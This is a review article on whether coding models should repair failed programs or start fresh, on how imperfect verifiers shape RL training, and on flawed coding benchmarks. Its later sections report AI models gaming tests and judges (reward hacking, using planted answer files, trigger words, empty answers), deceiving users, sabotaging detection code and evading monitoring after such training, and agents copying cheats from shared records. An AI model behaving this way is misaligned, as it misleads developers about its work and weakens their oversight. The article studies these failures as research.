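Debugging nearly always looks useful when a study compares it with a single attempt, because the model gets more chances. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (Verma, 2026) shows how misleading this comparison can be. A 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 56.6% of a set of short Python problems on the first try. It solved 68.8% with up to eight repairs, each based on the output of the failed test, and 74.9% with up to eight fresh programs instead.

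Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023), in *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, set the standard for a fair comparison. Their repair process has four stages:

1. The model writes one or more first drafts.
2. A test runner executes them and returns an error message or an example of wrong output.
3. The model explains what went wrong.
4. The model uses the explanation to write a repaired program.

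They compared the result with that of the same model writing the same total number of programs independently. For example, they compared 10 first drafts with one repair each to 20 independent programs. They tested Code Llama, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on problems from HumanEval and from APPS, a harder collection of interview and competition questions.

With GPT-4 on APPS, 10 drafts with one repair each had 1.05 times the pass rate of 20 independent programs. Two drafts with ten repairs each had only 0.97 times the pass rate of 22 independent programs. A varied set of drafts is more likely to include one that is nearly right, whereas ten repairs of a badly flawed draft may all fail. Repair helped GPT-3.5 slightly on APPS, and only with the largest numbers of drafts. The overall pattern was the same when Olausson and colleagues counted tokens, including those in the explanations.

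### Finding the fault

Olausson and colleagues suspected that repair was failing at the third stage because the models couldn't tell what was wrong with their programs, so they had stronger models write the explanations. They paired Code Llama with GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, and GPT-3.5 with GPT-4. Every pairing beat both self-repair and independent programs at every budget, although this comparison doesn't account for the stronger model's higher price.

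They also asked 16 people to explain the faults in 40 programs GPT-4 had written. GPT-4's repairs passed the tests 33.3% of the time when it used its own explanations and 52.6% of the time when it used the human ones. On competition problems, the rate rose from 3.7% to 14.7%. GPT-4's explanations were obviously inaccurate in 32 of 80 cases, compared with 7 of 80 for the people, and GPT-4 never expressed doubt. Only two of the human explanations contained code, so GPT-4 wasn't just copying a solution.

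However, a model might not be able to correct its program even if it knew exactly where the program failed. Some of the human explanations recommended a different approach to the problem, which a model might not think of on its own.

How well debugging works also depends on the type of error. In *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, Arimbur (2026) gave seven models up to four repair attempts per problem. The models fixed about 77% of undefined-name errors, but only about 45% of errors in which the program ran and gave the wrong output. An error message identifies the undefined name, whereas a wrong output could come from almost any line.

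### When does a repair beat a fresh program?

Suppose a fresh program succeeds with probability 0.3 and a repair of a failed program with probability 0.2. If the budget allows two programs, two fresh ones succeed with probability 1 − 0.7² = 0.51. One fresh program, followed by a repair if it fails, succeeds with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.44, so starting again is better in this case.

A better explanation of the failure can make repair the better choice. Human explanations made GPT-4's repairs 1.58 times as likely to succeed. The same improvement here would raise the chance of a successful repair from 0.2 to about 0.32, slightly above that of a fresh program. Repair can also be the better choice if it takes less compute. If two repairs take as much compute as one fresh program, and each has an independent 0.2 chance of success, the chance that at least one works is 0.36.

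The third possibility is that failures are correlated. The figure of 0.3 is an average over easy and hard problems, and a problem that has just defeated the model is probably a hard one. Let p be the average success rate of a fresh program, q the success rate of a repair after a failure, and ρ the correlation between the results of two independent attempts at the same problem. After one failure, a fresh program succeeds with probability p(1 − ρ), so a repair is the better choice if

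$$q > p(1-\rho).$$

With ρ at 0.5, a fresh program's chance falls from 0.3 to 0.15, and a repair with a 0.2 chance is better.

Correlations can be even higher for coding agents. *Continue or Restart?* (Srinivasan, Li and colleagues, 2026) analysed 147,002 attempts at real software issues and found correlations of 0.71 to 0.82. At those levels, an agent that succeeds 30% of the time on average would have less than a 9% chance of succeeding on a fresh attempt after a failure.

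This doesn't guarantee that repair will work better than starting again, because a problem that is hard to solve is often hard to debug too. Olausson and colleagues found that the success rates of writing and repairing programs rise and fall together, so it is difficult to predict which will do better on a given kind of task.

### Repairs that repeat the failed program

Repairs can also be correlated with the program they are meant to fix. Verma compared four kinds of retry on 378 problems, using small models with up to eight retries each.

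| Problems solved (%) | 1.5 billion parameters | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh program | 74.9 | 77.8 | 82.0 |
| Repair, told only that the program was wrong | 68.8 | 70.9 | 80.2 |
| Repair, with test output | 68.8 | 73.5 | 81.0 |
| Repair, with test output and a written diagnosis | 68.8 | 74.3 | 82.8 |

Showing the models test output gave no statistically detectable advantage over a pass/fail verdict alone. When the models could see their failed program, 33% to 68% of their retries were nearly identical to the previous attempt, compared with 2% to 14% when they started again from scratch. Writing a diagnosis first reduced this copying but used 2.5 to 5.5 times as many tokens as starting again.

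The disadvantage of repair shrank as the models improved, and at 7 billion parameters the differences could be due to chance. A better model's failed program is usually closer to a correct one, so staying close to it does less harm. Arimbur, who tested larger models, also reports that repair does better relative to starting again as models become more capable.

### Why later repairs help less

The first round of repair usually helps most. In Arimbur's tests on MBPP, Llama 3.3 70B fixed 58% of its failed programs in the first round. It fixed 23% of the remaining failures in the second round, 4% in the third and 8% in the fourth.

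Adnan and Kuhn (2025), in *The Debugging Decay Index*, describe this decline with the formula

$$E(t)=E_0e^{-\lambda t},$$

where E₀ is the success rate of the first draft, t is the number of repairs so far and λ is the rate of decline. Effectiveness halves every ln 2/λ rounds. For Qwen2.5-Coder, λ was 0.46, so effectiveness halved every 1.5 rounds. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, λ was 1.33 and it halved about every half-round. The formula fitted most of the 18 models well, but fitted three poorly, including a version of GPT-4.

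They conclude that most models lose 60% to 80% of their debugging ability within two or three attempts, but the decline in results doesn't show this. Models fix the easiest faults first, leaving harder ones for later rounds, so success would fall even if the model debugged equally well every time. Verma found that about half of the total gain came in the first two retries, and that further retries added little whether the model repaired its program or started again.

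Adnan and Kuhn's test of fresh starts is more useful. They gave nine models six attempts at each HumanEval problem and cleared the conversation once their formula predicted that effectiveness had fallen by half or, in another version, by 80%. Llama 3.1 8B's score rose from 72.6% to 82.3% with the earlier restart. Every model did better with at least one of the two timings, though two did slightly worse with the earlier one. But Adnan and Kuhn didn't compare this with writing six independent programs, which might have done better still.

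### Correct feedback that models don't use

A correct explanation doesn't always lead to a correct repair. Jiang and colleagues gave models feedback based on the right answer, then used a language model to classify the errors that two versions of Claude 3.7 still made after ten attempts. In 63% to 100% of these errors, depending on the subject, the model had received clear and accurate feedback but failed to use it. Most of the others came from poor feedback. The classifications agreed with those of human annotators on 96% of a sample.

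To force two Llama models to try something new, Jiang and colleagues had them generate 25 answers at a time and discarded any that repeated an earlier answer. Accuracy rose somewhat but remained below what full use of the feedback would have achieved. The questions covered maths, science and general knowledge, so the failure rate in programming could be different.

Newer models still have this problem. Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested two models on 1,000 more naturalistic examples. Feedback raised the share of problems fixed from 70% to 89% for the larger model and from 26% to 53% for the smaller one.

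### Can coding agents learn from their failed sessions?

A coding agent may spend most of a session reading files and running commands, so a restart discards much more than a short program. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared independent attempts with successive ones on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks that agents complete by typing commands. For successive attempts, the model summarised its previous attempt and read the summary before trying again. Each method had five attempts.

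| Tasks solved (%) | Independent, with verdicts | Successive, with verdicts | Independent, no verdicts | Successive, no verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.8 | 90.4 | 74.7 | 73.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 87.1 | 93.3 | 79.2 | 73.0 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 74.1 | 77.6 | 62.9 | 61.8 |

All three models did better building on their failures when tests gave a pass-or-fail verdict, but did better with independent attempts when they had no verdict and had to pick the attempt they thought best. With verdicts, the advantage of building on failures was only three to six tasks, though it stayed similar for Claude Opus 4.6 when the number of attempts rose to ten. The comparison matches attempts rather than tokens, so it doesn't account for the tokens used for the summaries.

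The source of the advice made a large difference for a weaker agent. *PAUSE* (Patel, Tan and colleagues, 2026) took 223 failed attempts by Qwen3-Coder at SWE-bench Verified tasks and resumed each from a point before the agent first edited the source code.

| Help on resuming | Failed tasks recovered (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 4.0 |
| Told to reconsider its reasoning | 5.8 |
| Plan from its own model | 5.4 |
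| Plan from Gemini 3.8 Flash | 13.9 |
| Plan from GPT-5.6 Sol | 35.4 |

Olausson and colleagues found the same pattern with stronger critics in 2023. The plans located the fault and also described the intended repair. Restarting with GPT-5.6 Sol's plan recovered 81 tasks, compared with 79 for resuming, but used 22% more of the agent's tokens. The quality of the plan therefore mattered far more than whether the agent started again.

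Results from two other experiments differ on whether the diagnosis has to fit the failure. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) found that intervening at the step suspected of causing the failure helped multi-agent systems more than rerunning them, while self-reflection and a critic did not. In *Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents* (2026), guided retries recovered 85.3% of 252 failures, compared with 68.3% for fresh attempts, but retries with guidance written for a different type of error recovered 86.1%. Those agents seem to have benefited from general advice about the task rather than from a diagnosis.

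An agent can also keep its code and discard the reasoning behind it. In *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) stopped attempts that a small model predicted would fail. They then restarted the agent without the old conversation but let it inspect and reuse the old code changes. This raised Qwen3.6-27B's success rate on SWE-bench Verified from 66.6% to 71.8%, while restarting from scratch reached only 66.8%. They avoided written summaries because these tended to keep the agent following its old reasoning. Summaries did help on Terminal-Bench, but there the agent had reliable feedback that the previous attempt had failed.

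Restarting an attempt before its outcome is known can reduce the number of tasks an agent solves. When Srinivasan and colleagues simulated restarts partway through an attempt, letting the agent continue solved more tasks than restarting in 216 of 224 settings with the same token limit. The agent's early behaviour barely predicted which attempts at a given task would succeed, so the restarts discarded useful exploration without reliably removing bad attempts.

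Very long sessions eventually lose their advantage over starting again. In *When Agents Slow Down* (2026), agents improved no faster than independent sampling once they had filled and compressed their context a few times, and running more sessions in parallel worked better as the budget grew. Updating the model's weights between attempts may avoid this limit. SDPO, which does this, needed about a third as many attempts as independent sampling on very hard problems.

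Reasoning models give mixed results on competition programming. In *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), independent programs consistently did better than successive ones. *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (2026) found the opposite with a different model. Given 160,000 tokens for either method, the model solved about 49% of problems by successive refinement and 45% by independent attempts. Running several lines of refinement in parallel did best, because each line could explore a different solution.

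## What does an agent learn when the success signal is wrong?

Debugging and restarting both depend on tests that can distinguish correct programs from incorrect ones. Like the tests an agent writes for itself, official tests sometimes give wrong results, and a model trained on those results learns from the errors too.

### Two-thirds of the rewarded solutions can be wrong

Suppose a verifier passes 95% of correct solutions and 10% of wrong ones, and the model is right 5% of the time. In 2,000 attempts, the results would be:

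| | Attempts | Pass | Fail | Average reward | Average advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct solutions | 100 | 95 | 5 | 0.95 | +0.81 |
| Wrong solutions | 1,900 | 190 | 1,710 | 0.10 | −0.04 |

The verifier is right about 90% of the attempts, but 190 of the 285 solutions it passes are wrong. Wrong solutions are so common that passing even 10% of them produces twice as many false passes as true ones.

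Training still moves the model in the right direction on average. GRPO subtracts the mean reward, 0.1425, from every reward. A false pass makes a wrong solution more likely, but the 1,710 wrong solutions that fail outweigh the 190 that pass.

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies, give the general rule. Let a be the share of correct solutions that pass, b the share of wrong solutions that pass, and c equal 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one. The expected reward is

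$$\mathbb{E}[r] = b + (a-b)\,c.$$

Every solution gets b, so subtracting the average removes it. This leaves the true reward multiplied by J = a − b, which is 0.85 in the example.

In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) worked out that a model trained with GRPO learns if J is positive, drifts if J is zero, and gets worse if J is negative. They then trained a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python while deliberately flipping some verdicts. As predicted, its accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when J was negative. In their theory, a lower positive J slows learning but doesn't change the final result.

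False passes slow learning more than false fails when correct solutions are rare. In the example, false passes raise the standard deviation of the rewards from 0.22 to 0.35. Because GRPO divides by this number, learning starts at about half the speed it would have with a perfect verifier. With a verifier that had the same J but made only false fails, learning would start at 92% of full speed. Gupta and Joshi cite matching results from Rad and colleagues' experiments. With J at 0.3, accuracy reached 14.6% when most errors were false passes and 16.0% when most were false fails, compared with 20.8% without errors.

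A developer who knows the error rates can correct for them by replacing each reward r with (r − b)/J, where b is the false-pass rate and J is 1 minus the sum of the false-pass and false-fail rates. With 10% false passes and 5% false fails, a pass becomes 1.06 and a fail −0.12, so correct solutions receive 1 on average and wrong ones 0. The correction has to come after GRPO's standardisation, which would otherwise cancel it. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) tested this with 10% false passes and 20% false fails, and the corrected training came close to the accuracy of training without errors.

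Some models tolerate random errors much better than the theory predicts, and others worse. Gupta and Joshi report that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 72.0% on MATH-500 with the verdicts flipped on 40% of the training questions, compared with 75.9% with none flipped. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% flipped, although J was still 0.4.

### When the verifier repeats its mistakes

The rule assumes that every wrong solution has the same 10% chance of passing. In practice, a wrong program that passes a test once will usually pass it every time. Suppose a tenth of the wrong solutions use one trick that always passes, and the rest always fail. The false-pass rate is still 10%, but the trick earns a reward of 1 while a correct solution earns 0.95 on average.

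At the start of training, 9.5% of attempts use the trick, nearly twice the share that are correct. Training never lowers that ratio, so the true success rate can rise to about a third at most. By then, nearly all the remaining wrong solutions use the trick, so b is close to 1, J is about −0.05, and further training replaces correct solutions with the trick.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues added errors like these to a verifier for decimal arithmetic in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026). Random errors only delayed learning. An extreme false fail, in which the verifier rejected every correct answer written in English, also only delayed it. One model learned to answer in Chinese and then improved as usual.

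Repeatedly rewarding wrong answers did lasting damage. Training with an accurate verifier brought accuracy to 85.6%. When the verifier also accepted any response containing the word "Certainly", accuracy stopped at 64.3%. When the word was "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%. A correct solution can easily begin with "Certainly". To include "python", the model wrote what looked like a program and made up its output, so the reward reinforced a habit that led to wrong answers.

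The verifier's initial error rate didn't predict how well training went. In another test, Egashira and colleagues used a verifier that accepted answers close to the right one, then one that accepted near misses on only one side, either too high or too low. The second verifier made fewer mistakes at the start, but training with it went worse, probably because it taught the model to overestimate or underestimate.

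Using an accurate verifier for one in ten updates largely repaired the runs that had stalled. Preventing a collapse required using it for half of the updates, and even then the model usually kept the behavior that triggered the false passes.

Mistakes in real tests can be less harmful, because there may be no single trick to learn. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Chuyifei Zhang (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 250 of MBPP's Python problems. One version was rewarded using the original tests, about three per problem, and the other using an expanded set of about 105 per problem. The original tests inflated the reward by 8.4 points, but the two versions' scores on new problems differed by only 0.2 points.

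Zhang audited all 2,821 false passes and confirmed that 48% were wrong. These errors were mostly varied, ordinary bugs that the model had also produced before training, and they didn't become more common during it. Two other models gave similar results. All three models were small and the training lasted only 400 updates, so a stronger model, or one trained for longer, might still find something to exploit.

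Wrong answer keys are more harmful when they match the model's own mistakes. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a model trained with its own wrong answers as the key earned 149% more reward than one trained with the true answers, because it already favoured those wrong answers. It then explored less and kept making the same errors. Gupta and Joshi report an average accuracy loss of 9.8 points across five maths benchmarks.

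### How accurate are the official coding tests?

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having engineers remove unfair tasks from an older benchmark, but many remained. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a second audit of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently. At least 82 of them (59.4%) had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions. Those 82 make up 16% of the full benchmark, and more flawed tasks may be among the other 362.

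The most common flaw was a test that required a specific implementation. In one task, the test imports a function called "get_annotation", which the task description never mentions, so a correct patch that uses any other name fails. OpenAI also found that every frontier model it tested could recall some tasks or their official fixes, and it stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

False passes are common too. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) wrote stronger tests and reran patches from the 30 leading agents. The new tests rejected 19.8% of the patches that had passed, which is well below the two-thirds in the worked example because strong agents solve most of the tasks. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. Stronger tests can also be unfair. According to *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, Yu and colleagues had to revise or remove new tests for 53 tasks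 because the tests were tied to details of the official fix. An earlier study cited in *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) found that 7.8% of passing patches from three systems were wrong.

*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) measured how many tasks would accept a wrong patch if a model tried to write one. Claude Sonnet 4 got one accepted on 22.4% of 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 57.8%. These rates include any patch that behaved differently from the official fix on some input, though such differences can be harmless. The rates were 8.2% and 21.8% when counting only differences on inputs that the bug report describes.

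Developers have already trained models on incorrect fixes that passed their tests. Rajan checked 873 passing patches from the training data for an open coding agent, and a model reviewer judged 6.9% of them to be wrong. In a second training set, the figure was 5.4%. No person checked these judgements.

Newer benchmarks have similar problems. OpenAI first recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation after a further audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. An agent-assisted review found tests that check too little in 4.1% of tasks, while human engineers found them in 9.4%. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) describes a revision of 102 SWE-bench Pro tasks, 75 of which were revised because their tests were too narrow. In a larger revision, engineers worked 404 hours and repaired or retired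 480 of the 731 tasks. Even so, Rajan found that the tests for 23 of 100 sampled tasks in the revised version would accept a wrong patch.

Unfair tests may also help explain why GPT-5.6's own tests were so much less useful than official ones on SWE-bench Pro. If an official test requires a detail that the description omits, an agent can learn it only from that test.

### How often do models cheat on tests?

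NIST, the US standards agency, describes reward hacking as models earning a high reward through solutions that their developers didn't intend. When a weak test misses an unintentional bug, the result is a false pass without deliberate cheating.

Rates of cheating vary widely between models and tests. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* gave 13 models tasks with tempting shortcuts, which the models took at rates from 0% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) to 13.9% (DeepSeek-R1-Zero). TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports more recent figures from the security company Gray Swan. Across 25 scenarios, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated at a rate of 0.8%, and Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 at 4.1%. Several other companies' models were above 10%.

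The Center for AI Safety measured far higher rates of cheating with CheatBench, which leaves a file containing the answer where the model can find it. Channel 24's *Випробування показали найбільш оманливий ШІ*, a Ukrainian news report, gives rates from 48.2% for OpenAI's Astra to 81.5% for Grok 4.6. The instructions didn't forbid using the file, so some of these cases are less clearly cheating.

### What training on cheats does to other behaviour

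A model that learns to cheat on programming tasks may also behave worse elsewhere. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* describes a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic gave a model hints about cheating and then trained it on real programming tasks. The model learned to cheat, and also began to deceive users and sabotage code meant to detect such behaviour. Further training on human preferences made it behave well in conversation but not in programming.

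The model's understanding of what it was doing seems to matter. The wider misbehaviour fell sharply when the training instructions said that cheating was allowed, and increased when they strictly forbade cheating. This may be another reason the ordinary bugs in Zhang's experiment did little harm, although Zhang didn't test for wider misbehaviour.

Golechha, Black and Bloom followed up this work at the UK AI Security Institute and, as the title of their paper *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* indicates, saw some of the same effect outside Anthropic's own training. Anthropic then trained an Opus-sized model on 80 production environments it knew to be exploitable. In simulated tests, the model carried out unauthorised cyberattacks, tampered with its reward and tried to evade monitoring. *Training a misaligned reward seeker* reports that the model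 still behaved well in tests without a clear grader. A developer who looked only at such tests would have missed the problem.

### Cheating can spread without any training

A wrong success signal can also mislead an agent whose weights never change, if it reads about other agents' successes. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that no honest solution could pass. The instructions forbade writing code just to get past that test. Agents working alone broke this rule 7% of the time. In teams that shared a record of past submissions, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

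A cheat in the record showed agents a method that worked and suggested that it was permitted. Vaid separated these two effects by changing only the label. When the record marked the same cheat as rejected, agents copied it much less often, but most still copied it. In a related test, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents who then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. Telling agents who worked alone that code passing the visible tests would be accepted led 30 of 68 to cheat, even with no example to copy.

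The habit carried over to a new problem in the same conversation. After seeing a cheat accepted, 70% of agents cheated on the new problem, compared with 32% of those that hadn't seen one. The habit mostly disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw a cheat accepted.

Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, but agents can also start cheating unprompted. *Can AI agents police each other?* (Kumari, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind study of 100 agents proving mathematical statements. One agent found a weakness in the proof checker, and others learned about it from a shared library of accepted proofs. Some agents noticed, warned the rest and suggested repairs.

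### Why did random rewards improve some Qwen models?

In a 2025 experiment that Gupta and Joshi discuss, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. J is zero when rewards are random, so the model should have learned nothing from them. Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse, and Qwen's gains mostly disappeared on the newer AIME 2025.

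One explanation is memorisation. Given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reproduce the rest 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) tested the idea on problems Qwen couldn't have seen, and only correct rewards produced consistent gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) found that rewarding wrong answers improved Qwen3-8B but not Llama or OLMo.

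Another explanation is the training algorithm's limit on how far each update can change a token's probability. With random rewards, this limit may strengthen habits the model already has, such as reasoning in code. Researchers still disagree about whether this effect is large enough to explain the results, and *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) cites experiments in which random rewards didn't reliably help.

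A Qwen model's gain on an old maths benchmark is weak evidence that it learned anything from the reward. This affects much of the field, since 44 of the 46 training studies in Gupta and Joshi's review used a Qwen model. They recommend adding a random-reward control, a second family of models and problems newer than the model. Comparing two methods on the same Qwen model is safer than measuring one method's gain, but one method could still score higher by drawing out more memorised answers. This doubt applies less to RLTF's gains from critique, because the model it trained was a Llama model.

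### Can critique catch what the tests miss?

A test checks only the cases it runs, but a critic can read a program and point out that it passes the tests without doing what the user asked. *EvilGenie* (2025) found that a language model reading the code detected clear cases of cheating very well, and that adding hidden tests improved detection only slightly.

Language-model judges are a much less reliable source of reward. On MATH-500, one rule-based checker had no false passes and a false-fail rate of 10.4%, while a language-model judge had a false-pass rate of 33.6% and a false-fail rate of 16.2%. The earlier formula gives a J of 0.90 for the rule and 0.50 for the judge. Some judges also accept very short, meaningless responses. Gupta and Joshi report that such responses raised the average false-pass rate to 80.6% for one Llama judge and 6.0% for OpenAI's o1.

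A model can discover such weaknesses by itself during training. In five of ten runs against one judge, the model collapsed, mostly into giving empty answers. Adding more judges may not help much, because they tend to make the same mistakes. In one study, nine leading judges together provided about as much information as two independent judges would.

Critics also struggle to repair faulty tests. Rajan had a model write new tests to block known wrong patches, but 61.9% of the new tests failed on the official fix. After Rajan discarded those, a judge model assessed whether the remaining tests would block the wrong patches. Of its positive verdicts that could be checked, 38% were wrong. It was more reliable to run each new test and keep it only if the official fix passed and the wrong patch failed, which produced working tests for 290 of 324 wrong patches in one training set. This method requires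 an official fix, which a developer has for old bugs but not for a new request.

Vaid's experiments set a correct critique against a wrong success signal. When one agent cheated and nobody objected, 61 of 80 teammates cheated too. After an honest agent posted a warning that named the faulty test and the rule, 12 cheated, and after two warnings, 2 did. But when the cheat was already labeled as accepted in the record, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning, compared with 20% when it had no label.
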